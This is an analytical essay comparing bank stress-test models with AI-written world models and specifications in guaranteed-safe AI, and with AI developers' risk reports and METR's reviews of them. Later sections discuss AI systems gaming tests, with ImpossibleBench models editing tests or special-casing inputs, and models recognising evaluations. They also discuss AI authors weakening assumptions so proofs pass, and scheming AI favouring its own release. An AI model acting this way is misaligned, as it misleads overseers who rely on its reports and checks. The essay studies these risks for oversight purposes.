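The Federal Reserve also sets part of large banks' capital requirements with models it writes and runs itself. Each year it invents a severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Banks supply data on their loans and investments, and the Federal Reserve's models estimate what the recession would cost each bank. If the models project that a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12% to 8.5%, the bank normally has to hold a buffer of about 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus an allowance for dividends.

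A bank has no discretion over how this requirement is modelled, but it can still lower the requirement by supplying wrong data, as a truck manufacturer can with VECTO, or by choosing which loans to make.

For years the Federal Reserve described its stress test models without publishing enough for a bank to reproduce the results. Banks complained that their capital depended on calculations they could neither check nor challenge. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve promised more openness "in an effort to avoid litigation", according to a statement quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. In October 2025 it proposed publishing the models' equations, variables and assumptions, with the reasons for them. The public would also be able to comment on each year's scenarios and on any material change to the models (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025).

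The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the reforms on 30 September. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the vote was 6–1 and that the final version provides for annual comment on scenarios and models and averages each bank's results over two years. Averaging makes requirements steadier but slower to respond. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from three percentage points to five, the average is only four in the first year.

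### Would disclosure improve the test?

If the Federal Reserve published its models, banks, academics and rival modellers could check the equations, and the Fed would have to defend assumptions that it might otherwise never revisit. JPMorgan's reviewers missed a simple spreadsheet error, and a regulator's staff could overlook something similar. Bowman has also stressed that publication is a matter of fairness, since a model that determines how much capital a bank must hold works much like a rule.

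But banks have little reason to point out mistakes in their own favour. If a model has ten errors, five that each raise the projected loss by 2% and five that each lower it by 2%, the errors roughly cancel out. If banks point out the first five and nobody finds the others, the projected loss ends up about 10% too low, even though every correction was right. Comments from people outside banking could identify the errors that favour banks, but few of these people have as much at stake or as many staff to spare.

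Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that disclosing the models would lead to less conservative modelling choices and to gaming by banks. A bank could game a published model while reporting only accurate figures. Suppose the model projects losses of 4% in a recession on all commercial property loans of a certain type, but some would lose 2% and others 6%. The riskier loans pay more interest, so a bank that knows the model can choose to hold only those. On $10 billion of them, the model would project a loss of $400 million, but the bank would lose $600 million.

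Forest developers can exploit Verra's new risk maps in the same way. In both cases, the regulator no longer lets the regulated party choose the model but still lets it choose what to apply the model to.

Secrecy makes this harder but can't prevent it, because banks see their own results every year and can work out roughly which loans the model treats leniently. Publishing the model would let every bank work this out at once, more quickly and exactly.

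Barr also worried that the test would stagnate if every important change had to go through public comment. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve delayed an update to banks' buffers while it considered the comments, keeping them at their existing levels instead of using that year's results. Barr dissented, calling those levels outdated in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026). This delay is weak evidence of how the process will work in normal years because it happened during a reform.

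It is too early to know whether banks are fitting their portfolios to the published models. If they are, lending should shift towards loans that pay a lot of interest relative to the losses the models project, and banks close to their minimum capital should shift the most. The Federal Reserve already collects most of the data it would need to check. It could also keep a second, unpublished model and watch whether the gap between the two models' projections grows, although banks would again object to secrecy if the unpublished model affected their capital requirements.

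### One model for every bank

When banks share a model, they can all be wrong about the same risk. Suppose ten banks each have their own model, and each model independently has a 10% chance of missing some new risk. On average one bank is unprepared, and the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. If the banks share one model with the same 10% chance of error, the average is still one, but the chance that all ten are unprepared rises to 10%. The system can usually absorb one failure, but ten at once would be a crisis. A shared model that underestimates a risk also gives every bank a reason to take more of it.

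A stress test can miss a risk because of its scenario as well as its equations. In the main scenario for the 2023 stress test, short-term interest rates fell almost to zero, as they often do in a recession. Silicon Valley Bank failed that March after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. It wasn't among the banks tested, but a bank that prepared only for that scenario would have prepared for falling rates rather than rising ones.

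Banks' own models are less diverse than the calculation assumes. They are estimated from much the same historical data, and many VaR models failed together in the financial crisis. If banks all want low capital requirements, their models will also tend to err in the same direction. A regulator doesn't have that motive, although it may face political pressure. The stress test is also only one of the requirements, so a leverage limit may still cover a risk that the test misses.

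Regulators could reduce the danger by continuing to collect banks' own estimates after those estimates stop affecting capital. If a bank's PDs for some group of borrowers were well above what the official formula implied, the formula might be understating their risk. The estimates would probably be useful, since the German banks' PDs were more accurate where they didn't yet affect capital.

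## Guaranteed-safe AI and world models written by AI

A regulator that replaces a bank's risk model needs staff who can write a better one. Such staff may not exist for an advanced AI system acting in a complicated world, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write the model that a proof of safety depends on. They compare their proposal to other safety-critical industries, where a developer must state every assumption behind a risk estimate and the regulator can challenge it.

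### What the proof covers

The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification that formally states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a checkable proof that the specification holds relative to the world model. Suppose an AI will run the cooling system at a chemical plant. The world model gives the possible temperatures and pressures after each action, and the specification allows at most one toxic release in 100,000 years. The AI's plan takes effect only if the verifier can prove that the plan stays within that limit.

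In the formal version, a policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions. The world model *m* takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ turns a policy and a world model into a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding a release. If *V*(π, *m*) is the verifier's calculation of that number, the system qualifies when

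*V*(π, *m*) lies in the permitted range

The actual plant does not appear in this condition, so a correct proof shows that the policy is safe in the world model, but not that the plant behaves as the model predicts.

A proof is still useful because it covers every case in the model, whereas testing can miss a rare failure. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof, however hard it was to find, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Nobody has to understand the AI that runs the plant either, because the verifier can check its outputs one at a time.

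### How people and AI would build the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 0 there is no explicit model. At level 1 the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read. At level 2 a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test whether the system gives enough weight to models that scientists have already proposed. At level 3 human experts audit the whole model. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. At level 5 the safety proof holds in every possible world, so it needs no model.

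One suggestion from Dalrymple and colleagues is to have a large language model write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is computer code with random quantities in it. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Experts can read the code, and the world model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly they audit it. AI could also propose safety specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

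The model need not be exact. It can include only an upper limit on a temperature, such as 50°C, and the proof must then work for every temperature below that limit. For people, it can list what they might do without giving the probability of each action. A sound over-approximation is a model that allows for everything that could really happen, and usually more. Its errors can lead to safe plans being rejected, but not to dangerous ones being accepted.

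Doubt about the model also weakens the guarantee in a calculable way. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that is certain to be safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

With ε at 0.1%, the guarantee is 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. To guarantee 99.999% over 1,000 steps, ε must be about one in 100 million. Somebody has to supply ε, and it is at least as hard to check as a probability of default.

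Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore keep checking the model after deployment. A monitor would compare observations with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverged.

### Research programmes in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through a £59 million programme (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). Dalrymple initially directed the programme. In late 2025 the agency cancelled an £18 million strand to develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

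ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. It attributed the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the earlier work. In its current call for proposals, ARIA asks for software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions, and a separate team will attack each verified system. Software is relatively easy to model because programmers define much of the environment in which their code runs. Some smaller projects on physical systems continue, including one that models pharmaceutical supply chains.

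Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI gets better at finding proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme is building tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so most of the evidence on whether such audits work is still to come.

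### Where discretion enters

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and to over-approximate those effects if feasible. The model's author must judge what is relevant and what is feasible. The table lists some of these choices, each with a similar one from an older industry.

| Choice | How it can lower the estimated risk | Similar case |
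|---|---|---|
| Variables left out | The model omits a way for the system to fail | Corrosion at Davis-Besse |
| Data window | The data come from quiet years | Bank default rates averaged over five years instead of 13 |
| Independence | The model treats linked failures as coincidences | Common-cause failure of two generators |
| Time horizon | The proof ends before the harm would occur | The seven-week delay at Davis-Besse |
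| Uncertainty bounds | The model allows too narrow a range of outcomes | The NRC's 2001 estimate, which had no range |

Variables missing from a world model are especially hard to audit, because an auditor can question a number in the code but has to think of a missing variable unprompted. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe that complex systems often fail because engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. They attribute the Fukushima and 737 MAX accidents to this mistake, alone or combined with faulty parts.

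Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that world models an AI learns from data are good at prediction but often leave out operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal links. For example, a model may have learned that collisions are more common in fog but be unable to show how a particular car's safety changes when its sensors get worse. Auditors also can't challenge operating assumptions that are missing from the model.

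The choice of time horizon can make a system look safer than it is, even if every other input is right. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving a system safe for a limited period and then verifying it again. If each daily proof allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, a year of such proofs allows about 1 in 275, so shorter periods need a lower limit on the chance of disaster.

### Two models of one plant

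A hypothetical chemical plant's cooling has failed once in 50 years, and that failure was within the last 20. After a cooling failure, a shutdown valve should stop the reaction. If the valve sticks, a scrubber should neutralise the gas. Two authors write world models from the same records.

| Input | Cautious model | Optimistic model | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling failures per year | 0.05 | 0.02 | 20 or 50 years of data |
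| Chance that the valve fails | 0.02 | 0.01 | Whether one failed test was a technician's fault |
| Chance that the scrubber fails, given that the valve has | 0.1 | 0.01 | Whether a shared power supply matters |
| Toxic releases per year | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million | Product of the three inputs |

A verifier can accept a correct proof based on either model. Under the cautious model, the proof shows that the plant will have one release in 10,000 years, ten times the limit of one in 100,000 years, so the AI may not run the plant. Under the optimistic model, it shows two releases in a million years, a fifth of the limit, so the AI may run it. Both calculations are correct, and neither author has entered false data.

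The scrubber's failure rate affects the result most. If it stays at 0.1, optimistic values for the other two inputs lower the result only to 2 in 100,000, which is twice the limit. If it is 0.01, the result is at or below the limit whatever the other two inputs are. An auditor who has only one afternoon should use it to check the power supply.

The framework's remedy is to include both versions in the world model. If the model is a set containing both, the proof must hold for the worse one, and the plan fails. If the author instead gives each version a probability, the plan passes only if the cautious version gets about 8% or less. The remedy works if the author includes the cautious version and gives it a fair weight, but those decisions are also left to the author.

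### Whether anyone can build a good enough model

Most published criticism concerns the accuracy of world models, whatever their author's motives. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of a Mars mission's risk of failure. Biology is even harder to model, and in 2022 a leading simulation of one unusually simple cell covered just 20 minutes of its life.

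Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a guarantee needs a sound model, not an exact one. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for example, researchers could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. They would not have to simulate a human body. Because this test over-approximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

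Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees can be enough if a simple backup controller is available, because the proof then only has to show that the backup could still recover the system after the next step or two. But that proof also depends on a world model.

Ammann concedes that the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. This makes the proposal more credible but narrower. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, complains that advocates cite well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but advanced AI in general to argue that they are needed.

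In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the framework has not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware" and adds that monitoring a system after deployment would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That last point goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on a model is a good reason to keep checking the model. The "vaporware" complaint, that the approach lacks demonstrations, is fairer. A defender answered that the paper was less than a year old, but ARIA has since turned to software, which postpones the harder test on physical systems.

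Dalrymple and colleagues' strongest defence is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed-safe AI speculative and would rather surround untrusted AI with simpler guards, though some of those guards also need a world model. But explicit assumptions help only if auditors examine them. FENOC made explicit claims about its inspections, and the NRC did not watch the tapes in full.

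Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the AI able to write such a model could be the same one people have reason to distrust.

### From firms to AI authors

In the older industries, some authors probably chose assumptions because they helped a model pass. We should expect the same of an AI author only if it can choose among assumptions, something favours a passing model, reviewers can't easily check the result, and penalties won't deter it.

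As the plant example shows, whoever writes a world model has discretion. They probably have more than a bank does, because a bank fills in a formula that the Basel Committee wrote, while the writer of a world model also chooses its structure.

Training could favour world models that pass verification, though this is less clear than it would be if the AI had capital to save. Suppose a developer rewards an AI in training whenever the verifier accepts a proof based on its world model. Assumptions that make proofs easier then earn more reward, and training strengthens the AI's tendency to make them, whether or not it has anything like a motive. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple says that a trusted proof checker is much harder to exploit in this way than ordinary software tests, because a proof must cover all cases. He is right if somebody else has fixed the theorem, but an AI that also writes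 the assumptions can earn the reward by making the theorem easier to prove.

Training could equally teach an AI to overstate every risk if auditors mark down only optimistic assumptions, much as banks overstated VaR when supervisors punished only low figures. So the direction of any bias depends on what the developer rewards, which outsiders may not know.

The developer's own interests are easier to predict. A company that has built an expensive AI system wants to use it. It can ask for 20 world models and submit one that passes. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of passing, at least one will pass 88% of the time, even if the AI is unbiased. This is the same selection problem as a bank trying eight VaR models, except that each attempt costs less. The evidence from banks, carmakers and carbon developers applies most directly here, because a firm is still making the choice.

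More speculatively, an AI with its own goals might write a favourable model for a system it wants people to release, perhaps a copy of itself. Ammann gives both honest mistakes and this kind of scheming as reasons not to fully automate world modelling, and wants human experts to write the models with help from narrow AI systems. The older industries provide no evidence on how likely scheming is.

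Ammann also proposes a defence against an AI that hides something harmful in a plan. The verifier can require a proof that only one plan meets the requirements, so the AI can only supply that plan or decline. This defence doesn't work for world models, because many different models can fit the same records.

Reviewers can check some inputs to a world model more easily than others. About 1,000 tests of the plant's valve would usually distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. But nobody can wait to see whether the plant has a release every 10,000 years or every 500,000, and a monitor might not reveal the shared power supply until it failed. A second AI could write a competing model, but two AIs trained on the same data may leave out the same thing. The NRC's models have a similar weakness where they use success criteria from operators.

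Penalties may not deter an AI. It has no property to lose, and nobody knows whether the prospect of retraining or replacement would affect its work. Retraining it after each error that auditors find could also teach it to make errors that they miss. A regulator can still fine the developer but, as with a failing bank, can't collect more than the company has left after a disaster.

The precedents give good reason to worry about developers choosing among models, but weaker reason to expect bias from the AI itself, since that depends on how its developer trained it.

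### Rerunning the work without the stakes

Unlike a bank, an AI can repeat the same job hundreds of times from the same starting point. Researchers could use this to run a deliberate experiment based on the German loan comparison, in which only one of two estimates for the same borrower affected capital. This idea is inferred from the banking research; Dalrymple and colleagues do not propose it. Researchers already run experiments on specifications that AI systems write, and could run similar ones on world models.

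They would give an AI the chemical plant's records and ask for a world model. In half the runs, chosen at random, the instructions would say that the plant will install an AI controller only if the estimated release rate is below 1 in 100,000 per year. In the other half, the instructions would mention no limit or decision. Unlike in the German data, selection couldn't explain a difference between the two sets of estimates, because every run would use the same records and the instructions would be assigned at random.

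If the estimates vary from run to run by a factor of about three, the experiment would need only about 300 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 22%, the lower of the two German estimates. Researchers could also move the limit to 1 in a million. The estimates should then fall to just under the new limit if they are strategic, and stay the same if they are honest.

A gap would not by itself show which set of estimates was better, because an AI might work more carefully when something depends on the answer. Researchers could find out by using simulated plants whose true failure rates they set themselves.

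The absence of a gap would not clear the AI either. Training may have made it optimistic in every run, with or without stakes, which the simulated plants would also help to expose. The AI might also detect the experiment and behave differently, as Volkswagen's software did in laboratory tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give this problem as a reason not to rely on testing alone, and it applies equally to tests of the AI that writes the world model.

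The experiment would also fail to detect a developer who picks the most favourable of many honest drafts. An auditor would need a log of every world model the AI produced to catch that. Such a log is easier to keep for software than for a team of bank analysts.

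## Evidence from AI developers' risk reports and AI-written specifications

AI companies already write their own arguments that their models are safe enough to use. Evidence about those companies is little help in judging specifications and world models that an AI writes, which researchers have begun to test separately.

### What the EU and California require

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet the safety requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that signs must write a safety framework before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the framework covers what will trigger an evaluation, which risks the company considers, how it forecasts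 and reduces them, and who is responsible. The developer must also send a report on each model's risks to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP.

The developer must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption depends partly on benchmark results, so a developer may be able to avoid an outside check by making a favourable comparison itself. But the AI Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

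California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law does not require an independent audit.

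SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It therefore covers falsification but not most cases of choosing permissible assumptions to make risk look lower. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

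### How a risk report argues

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misaligned models acting in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Unlike a bank's capital model, the misalignment section rates risk in words, based on a chain of claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without its knowledge, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely.

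Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking such hidden misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training processes, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. How strongly these reasons support the conclusion depends on how independent they are of one another.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that each of the four reasons alone would divide the odds by three. If the reasons are independent, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If they all share one weakness, such as models behaving well because they recognise tests, the four together may lower the chance little more than one would, leaving it at about 8%. This is the same problem as common-cause failure in a nuclear plant. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that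 its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Anthropic chooses the structure of the argument, as someone writing a world model does. It also sets the thresholds at which its own policy requires more caution. The August report includes an updated threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Some of what Anthropic reported was unfavourable to it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other disclosures, including a case where unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that only wanted a reassuring document could have left these out. But the overall ratings stayed at levels that let Anthropic carry on,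 so the disclosures are limited evidence that it would be candid when doing so would seriously harm its interests.

### Where METR agreed, and what it found inadequate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

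They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Their agreement therefore gives little reassurance about the next, more capable model. Similarly, if a supervisor accepted a bank's risk estimate only because the bank was still small, that acceptance would give little reassurance once the bank grew.

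The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion about an earlier report. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. That evidence included a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

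The survey summary also counted a missing answer as negative. A negative answer presumably meant that the model couldn't do the work in question, in which case the mistake favoured Anthropic's conclusion. One miscounted answer doesn't show whether the mistake was deliberate, but as with JPMorgan's spreadsheet, people tend to check a result less closely when they expected it. METR found the mistake by comparing the summary with the responses, and Anthropic planned to revise the report.

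METR and Anthropic found it harder to agree by November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two organisations agreed about the level of risk but differed on whether the threshold had been crossed. The disagreement about the threshold may matter more to a regulator, because a threshold is useful only if it triggers precautions before the risk becomes high.

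Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing AI developers' risk reports is premature. Companies do not yet make structured, standard claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests. The objection applies to honest developers too, because a risk estimate of "somewhat unlikely" is compatible with almost any outcome, whereas a bank's estimated probability of default can at least be compared with actual defaults.

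### METR's access compared with a bank supervisor's

METR has sometimes received more information than it did for the October review. In its review of a 2025 pilot report, METR (2025) describes receiving redacted and unredacted drafts, then getting further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review changed as a result. For a later report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

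Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much wider access in October. According to a news report by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks.

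| | METR's October review | METR's embedded team | ECB inspectors at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Internal risk report | Internal tools and conversations with staff | The bank's models, data and staff |
| Basis for access | Company's permission | Company's permission | Law |
| Power over the model | None | None | ECB can refuse approval or raise required capital |
| Publication | Company could veto or redact | No veto, redactions in set categories | Findings on individual banks usually stay confidential |

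METR has access comparable to a bank examiner's, but less power. It cannot reject or correct Anthropic's risk estimate, so its reviews do not count as validation. It can publish its disagreement, and in that respect the public learns more than it does from a bank inspection. Publication may also embarrass the company or prompt a government to act.

Redactions can take away much of that advantage. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted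 evidence, and outside experts can't help interpret it if they can't see it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR had itself disclosed those ties, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. The executive summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also acknowledged that METR's need for good relations with the companies had affected how it worked.

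Gyges is right about authority, because a company could end a review that depends on its permission just when the findings became awkward, even if every reviewer were scrupulous. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in a White House accord to use independent evaluators, but the pledge does not give those evaluators the ECB's powers. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which weakens the independence objection as a reason to reject the reviews altogether.

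Reviewers with legal power do not always use it, as JPMorgan's supervisor and the NRC at Davis-Besse showed. METR's embedded researchers could do better if they ask for raw records, such as monitoring logs, rather than summaries.

### Specifications that prove too little

Anthropic's August report includes a review of its misalignment argument by Claude, the company's own AI model. An AI reviewer may well find gaps in the logic, but its judgment is poor evidence of whether models like itself can be trusted. AI-written formal specifications are easier to study, because researchers can compare them with correct ones.

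Suppose someone asks an AI to specify a program that sorts numbers. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A complete specification also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Every correct sorting program satisfies the incomplete specification too, so testing it on correct programs will never reveal the omission.

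A proof can also be valid only because the specification is trivially true. If the specification limits toxic releases only when a temperature is both above 50°C and below 40°C, the verifier will accept any plan, because that condition never occurs. An AI may also write the specification from a finished program, so that it describes whatever the program does, including its bugs, and the proof is valid despite them.

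*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models write correct specifications. The researchers wrote 189 programming tasks, each with a correct specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each model had to write its own specification from an English description. The researchers tested these specifications on examples that included deliberately wrong outputs, which a weak specification would accept. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the original comparison, produced a sound and complete specification for 51% of tasks on its first attempt.

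The failures include specifications that are too strict or do not run at all, so that figure does not measure how often specifications are dangerous. It is also out of date, because models have become far better at formal mathematics since o4-mini came out in April 2025. But better provers don't solve the underlying problem, because they will prove a weak specification as readily as a strong one.

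Testing a specification against wrong examples catches only the mistakes that somebody thought to test. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter test on 161 problems, in which the model had to write a specification and then prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people. If the hidden specification is right, no trivial or weakened one can pass. This test would not work for a chemical plant, because nobody has a correct specification to compare against.

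People also make mistakes when they translate problems into formal statements. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 859 Lean statements that human experts had written for two widely used collections of mathematics problems. In the worse collection, 38.5% of the statements did not mean the same as the original problem. An AI's error rate is therefore a good reason to check both AI-written and human-written specifications, but it is not a reason to rely on human authors unless somebody has measured their error rate on the same task.

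### Mistakes and attempts to pass

The specification tests measure errors but don't show whether a model writes weaker specifications when it would benefit from doing so. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) comes closer, using ordinary programming tasks with tests changed to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass only by departing from the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised particular inputs.

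In one set of tasks, taken from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the altered tests 76% of the time. Incompetence can't explain that, because a program that is wrong by accident will rarely be wrong in the way the altered tests require. Some models may have treated the tests, rather than the instructions, as the guide to what the user wanted. If so, clearer instructions should make this misunderstanding less common.

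The experiment shows behaviour aimed at passing tests, but not that earlier rewards caused it. To show that, researchers would have to train copies of a model with different rewards and compare them. The models also did not write formal specifications. An AI that distorts code to pass a test might also weaken an assumption to complete a proof, and the randomised experiment proposed in the previous section would test this directly.

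### AI drafts of nuclear licensing documents

In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, announced that it would use a Microsoft tool to draft the engineering and safety analysis reports that accompany applications for nuclear construction permits and operating licences. The tool assembles text and data from existing documents, and people then check and refine the draft. If an applicant submits the finished report, NRC staff review it as they would in any other application.

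This is a more limited role than writing a world model, because engineers still do the underlying analysis. The likely errors also differ. A draft might copy a pump's capacity from the wrong design or carry over an assumption that held only at an older plant. Peer reviewers would probably notice a missing chapter more easily than a plausible number taken from the wrong source.

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, argue that licensing is part of the safety process, not just paperwork that a machine can speed up. Engineers who have to explain why a backup pump is sufficient may discover that it isn't, and they lose that opportunity if they only skim a fluent AI-written draft. Supporters of AI drafting can fairly reply that much of an application is repetitive, and that engineers who spend less time formatting it have more time for analysis.

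The announcement emphasised speed, which is not evidence of accuracy. A laboratory could measure accuracy by planting 50 errors in AI drafts and 50 in human drafts, then counting how many the usual reviewers find. If they find 40 in the human drafts and 25 in the AI drafts, an AI draft would need to start with at most 40% as many errors as a human draft to be as reliable after review.

### AI-written models and real outcomes

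Researchers have tested AI-written models of the world against real outcomes, but for forecasting rather than safety proofs. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) had an AI system write and repeatedly revise programs that predict US hospital admissions for COVID-19. Fourteen of the programs predicted recorded admissions better than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined forecast, which pools models from many expert teams.

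The system kept the programs that scored best on accuracy. It had no safety limit to meet and wasn't rewarded for low forecasts. The result is strong evidence that AI can write good models when it is rewarded for accuracy and outcomes arrive every week. It doesn't show what the same system would write if it were rewarded for completing a safety proof.

AI can also write usable simulators when the rules are known. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of ten games and some recorded play, had it write each game as a program, and checked the programs against recorded moves. A player that used these programs to plan ahead matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games. Unlike the rules of a game, though, the description of a real facility can omit something important, such as a power supply shared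 by two safety systems.

None of these experiments compares a world model written to support a safety proof with what later happened in a physical system. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how often these models omit something important or whether they are biased towards approval. A regulator would therefore have to judge each model by its assumptions, without a record of how similar models had performed. The lack of evidence does not show that AI-written models are worse than human-written ones.

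Part of that record would be quick to build. Across 200 plants like the one in the earlier example, the cautious model predicts ten cooling failures a year and the optimistic one predicts four, so a few years of maintenance records would usually show which prediction was closer. But for toxic releases across the same 200 plants, the cautious model predicts only one every 50 years, and the optimistic one predicts one every 2,500 years.
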